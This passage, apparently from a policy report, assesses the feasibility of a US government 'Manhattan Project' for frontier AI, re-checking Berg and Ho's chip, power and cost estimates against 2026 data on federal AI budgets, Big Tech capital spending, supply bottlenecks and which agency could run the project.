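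About nine-tenths of those chips did not exist yet, since $99 billion buys only 2.2 million H100s at $45,000 each. The two routes also include many of the same chips. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is close to what American companies were on course to spend anyway. The government could have both 17 million chips of its own and another 27 million from companies only if manufacturers made far more.

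The paper gives a figure of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a run by this route. However, 27 million chips running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization with 8-bit arithmetic would perform only 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the paper's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take 65 percent utilization or a run of about 160 days.

The choice of total affects how far ahead of the trend the project would be. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If it grew fourfold a year from Grok 3 in early 2025, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029 and 3 × 10²⁹ late that year. A project that finished in December 2027 would be about 15 months ahead on the lower total and nearly two years ahead on the higher one, which is close to Berg and Ho's figure of about two years.

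Berg and Ho expect a four- to fivefold gain from consolidation alone. The largest runs grow by about that much each year, so the project could immediately start a run that the leading company would otherwise reach a year later.

Data from 2026 broadly support this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing the leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it:

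| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |

The figure for xAI comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together the five labs had about 6.2 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If computing grows fourfold a year, merging them would save about 11 months. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

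A project that also took over computing from cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller AI companies would gain more. Assuming chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. At that share, the country would have about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 6.6 times OpenAI's total and worth about 16 months. Most of it belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

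The gain from pooling US computing is shrinking as the leading companies take a larger share. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If both rates continued, all US computing would be only 3.7 times OpenAI's by the end of 2027, and pooling it would save 11 months instead of 16. The gain also comes only once, because after the merger the project could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips.

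Pooling the chips would also interrupt their current work. OpenAI spent about half its computing budget on research and development in 2025 and most of the rest on running its models for users. A 100-day run on every American chip would shut down those services, the systems that choose advertisements on Google and Meta, and smaller experimental runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, calls such experiments essential before a long and costly run.

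Berg and Ho underestimated how fast the supply of AI chips would grow. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. Epoch finds that yearly sales grow about 2.5-fold, which gives the 33 million for 2026. Assuming the same US share and a three-month delay for installation, about 30 million should be running in the United States by the end of 2026. The country would then have passed 27 million one year earlier than Berg and Ho expected, without a national project.

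### The power estimate is too low

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. They start with about 1,400 watts per H100, including cooling, and assume that new chips do 40 percent more computing per watt each year. They then multiply by the 40 percent utilization rate. Without that last step, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

The step is almost certainly a mistake. A chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed still uses most of its power, because it keeps drawing electricity while it waits for data. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At that rate the project would average 11 to 15 gigawatts, but its power supply would still have to cover the 18.5-gigawatt peak.

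Other systems, existing and projected, also suggest a higher figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the 2030 projection in the table by extrapolating the growth of the largest clusters since 2019. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the largest cluster operating in late 2026.

| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 gigawatts |
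| Berg and Ho, without the utilization step | 685 | 18.5 gigawatts |
| Colossus 2, with a tenth added for overheads | 930 | 25 gigawatts |
| Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, 2030 | 1,000 | 27 gigawatts |
| Projected leading cluster, 2030 | 445 | 12 gigawatts |

Even with the chips projected for 2030, the project would need 12 gigawatts. Epoch's 2024 study estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming 2030 chips and around 200 days of training. Finishing that run in 100 days would take about 13 gigawatts.

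At Berg and Ho's price for gas-fired plants, 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, or 3 percent of the $732 billion budget. Getting that much power to one place by 2027 would be much harder than paying for it. Berg and Ho argue that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for that year would be enough, but those plants would supply less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. They also suggest expanding a planned site in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from existing plants. Reaching 7.4 gigawatts this way would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's, while reaching 18.5 would take 10 percent of Texas's or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's.

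No company plans anything close to this size. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 gigawatts for computing equipment in 2028. The 99 data centers Epoch tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is barely more than this project would need.

The government could avoid the problem by splitting the run across many sites. Berg and Ho considered a single site because it is the hardest case. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a US network of data centers could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts to one run by 2030, if the links between sites could carry enough data.

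At the newer prices, the same money buys more chips, which need more power. Spending $100 billion a year for three years would require 7 to 11 gigawatts, $244 billion a year would require 17 to 26, and $1 trillion a year would require 69 to 107. These estimates are based on Colossus 2's power consumption and an assumed 40 percent improvement in efficiency each year. The whole country generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

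### Why ten times the money buys less than ten times the computing

Berg and Ho's formula assumes that chips cost the same however many the government buys, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of higher demand on prices. The omission would hardly matter for a small buyer, but all the sums in the range are large compared with worldwide capital spending on AI, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

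In a simple model of the effect, manufacturers cannot increase output in the first year, and other buyers together keep spending $1 trillion. Prices rise until total spending buys only the available chips, and the government's share of the chips equals its share of the spending.

| Government spending | Share of world supply at unchanged prices | Share after prices rise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
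| $100 billion | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| $244 billion | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Spending ten times as much buys only about five and a half times as many chips. In practice, manufacturers would raise output somewhat, but companies might also bid more to keep their place in the queue. The largest cloud companies could afford to, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

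Much smaller increases in demand have already raised prices. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch thinks the most likely cause was purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. If a government project paid 30 percent more for everything, it would get 23 percent less computing for the same money.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. They also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand raised prices in those industries in 2025. TSMC depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A government that paid for more of one component would get no more chips until the other suppliers caught up.

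Larger orders also take longer to deliver. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long each stage takes as a developer's investment grows:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
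| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected longer waits to delay this until about 2035. The delays add up because investors want to see results from one round of spending before funding a larger one.

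Some of the argument applies less to a government, which would not have to wait for customers to prove that the previous cluster was worth building. Epoch notes that massive early spending by an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten the timeline. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while most projects of that size took one to two years. But a new chip factory would take longer than the three years in Berg and Ho's scenario. Until it opened, most of the project's chips would have to come from production that companies were counting on.

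The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch estimated a delay of one year per tenfold increase, but acknowledged that it could be as short as four months.

Technical limits also matter at the top of the range. Training has to process its data in a sequence of steps, and adding chips speeds up each step only to a point. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that this would cap training runs at somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. The largest run in the price table is within a factor of three of the lower figure. Data could run out sooner. The study's low estimate for the largest run that the available text, images and video could support by 2030 is 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

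A large training run would cost much less if the government waited. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster in June 2030 will have two million chips, use 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. At the utilization and precision Berg and Ho assume, it could complete a run of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho's project would spend $586 billion on hardware to complete a slightly smaller run two and a half years earlier.

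### How the 2027 projection compares with late 2026

The largest training run that Epoch knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Berg and Ho's lower figure is 240 times as large, and the headline figure is 400 times as large. The true gap is probably smaller because developers rarely publish the size of their runs. Epoch's estimates can be imprecise even for well-known models such as Claude Opus 4, for which it gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

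Clusters are easier to measure, since satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Colossus 2, today's largest, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1.2 gigawatts of power for computing. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, in 100 days it could complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about a twelfth of their lower figure. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in five days, so its size doesn't explain why the known runs are so small.

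| Cluster | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Berg and Ho's project, bought with $732 billion | 17 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Berg and Ho's project, pooled from US companies | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site would reach 17 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2028, a year after Berg and Ho's date. Current plans fall below this trend, which would give nearly 6 million by January 2028. The largest site Epoch expects by then is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million.

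Berg and Ho's project would have about five times as much computing as Hyperion. If computing grows fourfold a year, that is a lead of a little over a year, compared with the two years they claimed. Companies could narrow the lead further by linking several sites for one training run, as the government would probably have to do.

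## What Washington and private companies spend now

Federal agencies commit about $3 billion a year to all AI contracts. They have also requested about $55 billion for chips and data centers, but most of that money depends on a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together put more than $700 billion into capital investment in 2026, most of it for AI.

### Federal AI contracts

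*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), found 1,743 federal contracts that contained the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could order up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of that maximum, the Department of Health and Human Services for $138 million and NASA for $45 million.

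Spending commitments rose sevenfold, from about $400 million a year to $2.9 billion a year. The totals differ by more, a factor of nearly eleven, because the previous count of $675 million covered 20 months and the new one covers 30. The potential value is a ceiling. Most of it comes from contracts in which each order is priced separately, and agencies may never order that much.

The count is a poor measure of computing because it includes consulting contracts that mention AI and leaves out data-center contracts that don't. Denford and colleagues classify 98 percent of spending as professional services and information, but the amounts they list add up to only $4.4 billion of potential value. That is close to the total in their 2024 study, so the breakdown probably describes older contracts. If the pattern still holds, most of the money buys services and software.

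Military AI software has a separate budget problem. The Pentagon pays for most of its commands' software from the operations and maintenance accounts that also fund training and repairs, and the war with Iran has drained those accounts. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) notes that the request had no dedicated line for AI software. The closest was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company sells such software and could gain from the dedicated line the article recommends.

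### Requests for chips and data centers

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made the largest federal request for AI computing: $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027 (*Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). About $33.7 billion would buy equipment and facilities, and $12.3 billion would go to operations at the agency that runs the military's networks.

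Most of the equipment money, $29.5 billion, is for a program called AI Arsenal. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon would build hardened data centers for secret work at several sites and fill them with government-owned AI chips. The wider request also covers computing that contractors own and operate, regional centers near military commands, and containers of chips for use in the field. The containers would presumably run finished models, so not all of the $46 billion is for frontier computing.

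At Berg and Ho's prices, $33.7 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, including buildings. At the newest chip prices, it might buy 1.4 million, though hardened buildings would reduce both figures. The higher figure is close to the size of Colossus 2. The Pentagon could train a frontier model with that many chips if it put them in one place, but it plans to spread them across several sites and many uses.

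All $46 billion is part of the $350 billion defense package that stalled in Congress. After the November elections, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers told reporters that any such bill would have to be "skinnied down" to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, Newsroom America reported.

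Senate appropriators moved part of the package into their regular defense bill, and that part seems to reflect priorities other than AI computing. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome that the White House had sought through reconciliation. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names drones, missile defense and shipbuilding among the areas that would share an extra $92 billion. It does not name AI computing, though the list is not exhaustive.

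In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the reconciliation money the department could not buy as much or move as fast. It might turn to cheaper autonomous platforms instead, MeriTalk reported. If Congress passed the full package and AI spending followed the pattern CBO expects for the whole package, the Pentagon would pay out only about $2 billion of the $46 billion in 2027 and about $15 billion in 2029, the peak year.

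In May 2026 the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a smaller, secret request from the intelligence agencies for $9 billion for AI chips and the facilities to run them. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner.

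The agencies had not budgeted for data centers with the power and liquid cooling that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need. Without those chips, the CIA and the National Security Agency could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. These networks never connect to the public internet, so companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centers to serve them. By the same calculation as for the Pentagon, $9 billion would buy between 160,000 and 370,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.19 million that Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025.

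In 2019, the world's leading AI supercomputer was the Energy Department's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues found that by March 2025, xAI's first Colossus cluster had more than 50 times Summit's performance, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year among the leading company systems and 1.9-fold among the leading public ones, so the ratio between them grew by about 40 percent a year.

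Companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. These shares are approximate, because the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of total capacity. They are also based on ownership, so computing that a government rents from a company counts as the company's.

### The Genesis Mission

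President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Scientists would use it to train models for their fields and to test hypotheses with AI agents. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the program depended on agencies' budgets.

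In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to AI research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that they chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The awards seem to have come from a single funding call, which *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts at $293 million. That would average about $1 million per project, and the rest of the $5 billion would pay for other work at the dozen or more agencies involved.

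Some of the $5 billion may also be money that agencies would have spent on research anyway. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the program set up in February to work with the private sector. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged about $700 million in total. Credits let researchers use a company's computers without paying, and they may cost the company less than their stated value.

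Even if all $2.4 billion went to computing, it would be small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that AI computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently for a year's use. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 160 to 240 megawatts for a year. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

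So very little of the Genesis Mission is frontier computing. If the agencies pooled all $5 billion and rented a one-gigawatt cluster at cost, they could pay for one or perhaps two 100-day training runs. Instead, they are dividing the money among many research teams, which is a reasonable way to find out where AI helps science but will not produce a frontier model.

| Federal program | Amount | What it mainly buys | Status |
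|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Probably services and software | Committed |
| Intelligence agencies, money from other purposes | $0.8 billion | Computing | In progress in May 2026 |
| Intelligence agencies, new request | $9 billion | Computing | Needed Congress's approval in May 2026 |
| Pentagon, Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46 billion | Computing and its operation | Depends on reconciliation |
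| Genesis Mission, federal money | More than $5 billion | Research | Committed |
| Genesis Mission, company contributions | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing | Pledged |

Of the federal money in the table, only the $800 million was clearly going to buy advanced AI computing. If the two large requests don't overlap, they total $55 billion, or 0.17 percent of GDP, which is less than half the Manhattan Project's peak share.

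### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They spent just over $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, they take 20 days to spend $46 billion, the Pentagon's entire request for AI infrastructure.

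| Company | Expected in January | Expected in October | Spent in third quarter | October figure as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | 0.69% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | 0.63% |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | 0.53% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | 0.44% |
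| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion | 2.3% |

Each company is spending at least as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did in 1944. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' share, because they spend some of the money outside the United States.

The totals also leave out some computing that the companies will use. Meta owns a one-fifth stake in data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the finished buildings in 2028 and 2029. Much of that cost will therefore appear in its accounts as rent rather than capital spending.

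None of the four companies gives an exact figure for AI spending. Amazon's cloud division accounted for 65 percent of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and the rest presumably went mostly to warehouses and other businesses. Excluding about 35 percent of Amazon's budget for the year reduces the four-company total to about $650 billion. Alphabet says the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI, but all the cloud companies also build for ordinary computing. If 80 to 100 percent of the $650 billion is for AI, AI spending is $520 billion to $650 billion, or 1.6 to 2.0 percent of GDP.

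About 65 percent of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Berg and Ho assume four years. A government with $400 billion of chips would need to spend about $67 billion a year to replace them every six years, or $100 billion a year to replace them every four. Four years is probably the better assumption for a project that has to stay at the frontier, because old chips may still be useful for running models after they are too slow for the largest training runs.

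The companies can no longer pay for this growth as comfortably from their profits. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion over the latest year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in one day after its October results, though investors were also worried about slower growth in its search business.

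Even so, Amazon expects its capital spending to be "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, which would make it hard to cut back quickly.

Patel's forecasts are higher because they cover the whole industry, including chip factories and energy suppliers. Patel puts capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026, about $2 trillion in 2027 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. The 2027 forecast looks high beside Patel's own estimates of new computing capacity, which are 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. Spending would nearly double in 2027, while new capacity would grow by two-thirds. Spending might grow faster because suppliers build factories early for later years, or because prices rise.

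Denford and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026. That is far more than any estimate for data centers and chips, so it must include much besides computing.

OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the new capacity. Patel says they will together receive about 30 percent of the computing added this year and 40 to 50 percent next year. Their share this year looks smaller when measured in power. Each started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts, and if each grows to between 5 and 6, they will together gain 6 to 8 of the 30 gigawatts added, or 20 to 27 percent. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, each company would gain the use of $120 billion to $160 billion worth of computing in one year. If the government spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project, it would have about $127 billion.

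### What the 1 percent limit measured

The four companies' capital spending has passed the 1 percent of GDP that Carey treated as the most a government would spend, so that limit may have been too low. The companies passed it in two years of rapid growth, without a tax increase or an act of Congress. The economy supplied the chips, buildings and workers, so it could presumably do the same for a government that paid as much. Spending $1 trillion a year on computing, the top of the range, no longer seems far-fetched, since Patel thinks the industry spends about that much now.

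But the limit applied to a single training run, and nobody has shown that any run has come close to it. If OpenAI used all of a 5-gigawatt supply for one 100-day run, the run would use about $14 billion worth of computing, or 0.04 percent of GDP, by the method used earlier for Abilene. A run at 1 percent of GDP would cost more than twenty times as much.

Companies also expect to get their money back. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from computing that costs $10 million to $15 million. A government that trained models for secret use would have no comparable income, and Congress would have to weigh the cost against defense, benefits and taxes. The companies' budgets are therefore much weaker evidence of what Congress would spend than of what investors will risk for a return.

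The 1 percent limit is therefore better read as a political limit than as a limit on what suppliers could deliver. Private spending shows that suppliers can now turn such sums into computing, but it gives little reason to raise the political limit. If anything, the events of 2026 suggest a lower one, because Congress has not funded a request equal to 0.14 percent of GDP. That evidence is also weak, since AI computing was a small part of the $350 billion package lawmakers were considering.

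### Whether public money would add computing

A government order adds to the world's computing only if it leads to chips or power plants that would not otherwise have been built. When suppliers have already sold everything they can make, the order mostly takes chips from other buyers. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and the company lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In these conditions, nearly all of a large federal purchase would displace private purchases in its first year.

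The government would also bid against companies that can afford to pay much more than the current price. If the Pentagon spent all $46 billion renting computing at the current $12.5 million per megawatt, it would get about 3.7 gigawatts for a year. At $50 million per megawatt, which is how much revenue Anthropic has earned per megawatt, it would get 0.9 gigawatts. One federal order of this size would not quadruple the price, but Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 percent of new computing in 2028. A government project that started then could get only a half or a quarter of the computing that officials had planned.

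Government chip purchases would probably hurt the leading laboratories least. They earn the most from each chip, so they can outbid smaller AI companies, universities and start-ups when supply is short. Unless the government used its legal powers to take chips from those laboratories, its purchases would tend to raise costs for everyone else and leave the largest private projects nearly as large as before.

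Companies have little reason to build data centers for secret work without a government customer, so federal spending on secure facilities could increase the computing available to intelligence agencies and the military, even if the chips come from the same limited supply. But Amazon already announced a $50 billion effort in 2025 to upgrade its government cloud services, which is more than the Pentagon's entire request. If the Pentagon built its own data centers, it might replace part of that investment.

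A government that wanted more computing in total would do better to pay for the equipment that limits production. Dwarkesh estimates that about $6 billion invested in chip factories can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. The estimate is rough, since it came from running a language model on SemiAnalysis's data, and it leaves out the data centers and power plants. But it is much less than the roughly $40 billion that a gigawatt of computing costs to buy and run.

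Patel agrees that more money would expand supply but expects the supply chain to react slowly. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for ASML's chipmaking machines, is planning for about 100 of the most advanced machines a year by 2030. Patel thinks $10 billion for Zeiss would raise that number, though every other company in the chain would have to expand too. Private buyers have not offered the money, partly because they need their capital for data centers. A federal dollar could add the most here, but much of the money would go to foreign companies and the extra chips would arrive years later.

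The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital could make such investments. It lends to companies that can relieve bottlenecks in important supply chains. The 2027 request includes $20 billion to cover expected losses and other costs on up to $200 billion of loans, which would go to many industries besides chips. The $20 billion is also in the stalled $350 billion package.

Federal purchases would add more computing capacity if private spending fell. If investors lost confidence and companies canceled orders, chip factories and half-built data centers would have capacity to spare, and the government could buy it without outbidding anyone and pay less per chip. But Congress would have to approve a large AI budget just after private investors had decided they had spent too much.

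## Obstacles inside the government

If Congress gave an agency $100 billion for frontier computing, the agency would still have to buy the chips, find a secure place for them and hire researchers who earn far more in industry. It would also have to keep the work going under at least one new president. Agencies have managed all of this on smaller computing projects, but rarely quickly. The difficulties are smaller when the government owns a project and pays a contractor to run it than when federal employees run it.

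### Which agency would own the project

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own a national AI project. They concluded that if a single department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Energy Department.

| Possible owner | Useful legal authority | Computing experience | Main committees in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
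| Energy Department | Can hire contractors to run whole laboratories; controls nuclear secrets | Decades of supercomputers, but little large-scale AI training | Energy and science committees; Armed Services for nuclear weapons |
| Defense Department | Broad power to sign flexible contracts for prototypes | Classified networks and some supercomputers | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret budgets; the CIA can spend outside ordinary purchasing rules | Secure computing, much of it from cloud companies | Intelligence committees |
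| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Unsettled, so committees would compete for it |

The Department of Energy's best qualification is its record with supercomputers. Its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was the world's fastest in its time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). The department also knows how to protect weapons secrets and already runs the Genesis Mission. But Harris and Harris concede that it has limited experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI. Its entire budget is about $50 billion a year, so a $100 billion project would triple it. The money would come through the appropriations subcommittees that also fund dams and harbors.

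The Defense Department is used to larger sums, and its leaders want to move fast. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The order calls for replacing components "at commercial velocity", according to Singh (2026), *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. Singh objects that the order takes an arms race for granted. The order does not give the department people who can train a frontier model, and military commands would want the computing for their own work.

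An intelligence agency could keep the project secret most easily, but would have the hardest time hiring foreign researchers. Few members of Congress could examine its spending.

Congress could exempt a new agency from the usual rules on pay and purchasing, but it would first have to pass a law creating the agency. NASA was able to open in October 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, because it took over an existing aviation research agency with about 8,000 employees. The government has no comparable group of frontier AI researchers to build on.

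Dividing the work among agencies has a poor record in computing. A 2015 initiative gave ten agencies a joint strategy with 71 separate efforts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that they had taken steps on all 71 but had generally received no money for the strategy, so they fitted the work into existing programs. The largest part, exascale computing, had a clear owner and a budget. The Energy Department committed $2.2 billion to it from fiscal 2016 to 2020. Exascale machines perform at least a billion billion operations per second, a mark the department's Frontier machine passed in 2022.

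Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some inside the government, thought the government would do a bad job of running a project day to day, whether through the Energy Department or any other. Frontier AI changes fast, and developers have to commit people and money before they know what will work. Harris and Harris would therefore limit officials to supervising the project generally and closely monitoring security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. AI companies would supply the technical skill.

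Harris and Harris's interviewees included former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives, data-center builders and constitutional lawyers. Their accounts are good evidence of what could go wrong, but weaker evidence of how common an opinion is, because most interviewees are anonymous and the study gives no count for this finding. Its "most" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent. People at AI companies also have an interest in keeping the work. But Harris and Harris want a larger government role, so they had little reason to exaggerate doubts about the government's competence.

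A forecasting workshop reached a similar view. Its six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, as it had managed Cold War projects, because the talent is specialized and works for private companies. In a 2025 Washington Examiner opinion article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye treats the workshop as confirmation that a second Manhattan Project is not feasible. Eleven people's forecasts cannot establish that, but they make it less likely that the doubts come only from Gladstone's contacts.

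### Buying the computers

Federal purchasing rules are meant to stop officials from overpaying or favoring particular companies. An agency normally has to document what it needs, compare ways of meeting the need, invite bids and judge them by announced criteria. A losing bidder can challenge the result.

El Capitan, a $600 million supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, shows how long this can take. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which is run by a contractor, managed the purchase. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) gives the dates through March 2024, though those after 2020 were still plans.

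| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Livermore documents the need for a new machine |
| January 2018 | Livermore drafts a comparison of alternatives |
| April 2019 | Research contract with the manufacturer Cray, for up to $105 million |
| July 2019 | Contract to build the machine, for up to $523 million |
| February 2022 | Decision on whether to go ahead with the full machine, moved from December 2020 |
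| September 2023 | Full machine ready for unclassified work |
| March 2024 | Machine ready for classified work |

The plan for El Capitan allowed six years and four months from the first document to classified use, but the machine was late. In June 2024, the Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* (2024) still listed it as coming online in 2025.

Purchasing procedure explains less of the delay than one might expect. Livermore took 20 months to go from the statement of need to the construction contract, and NNSA allowed another 56 months for the rest of the project. The machine had to be at least ten times as fast as NNSA's best existing one and use technology that no company yet sold, and Cray first had to build three pilot systems. NNSA also left parts of the design open so that it could use newer technology, and negotiations over one of those parts delayed the decision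 on the full machine by 14 months. In return, officials expected much higher performance at no extra cost.

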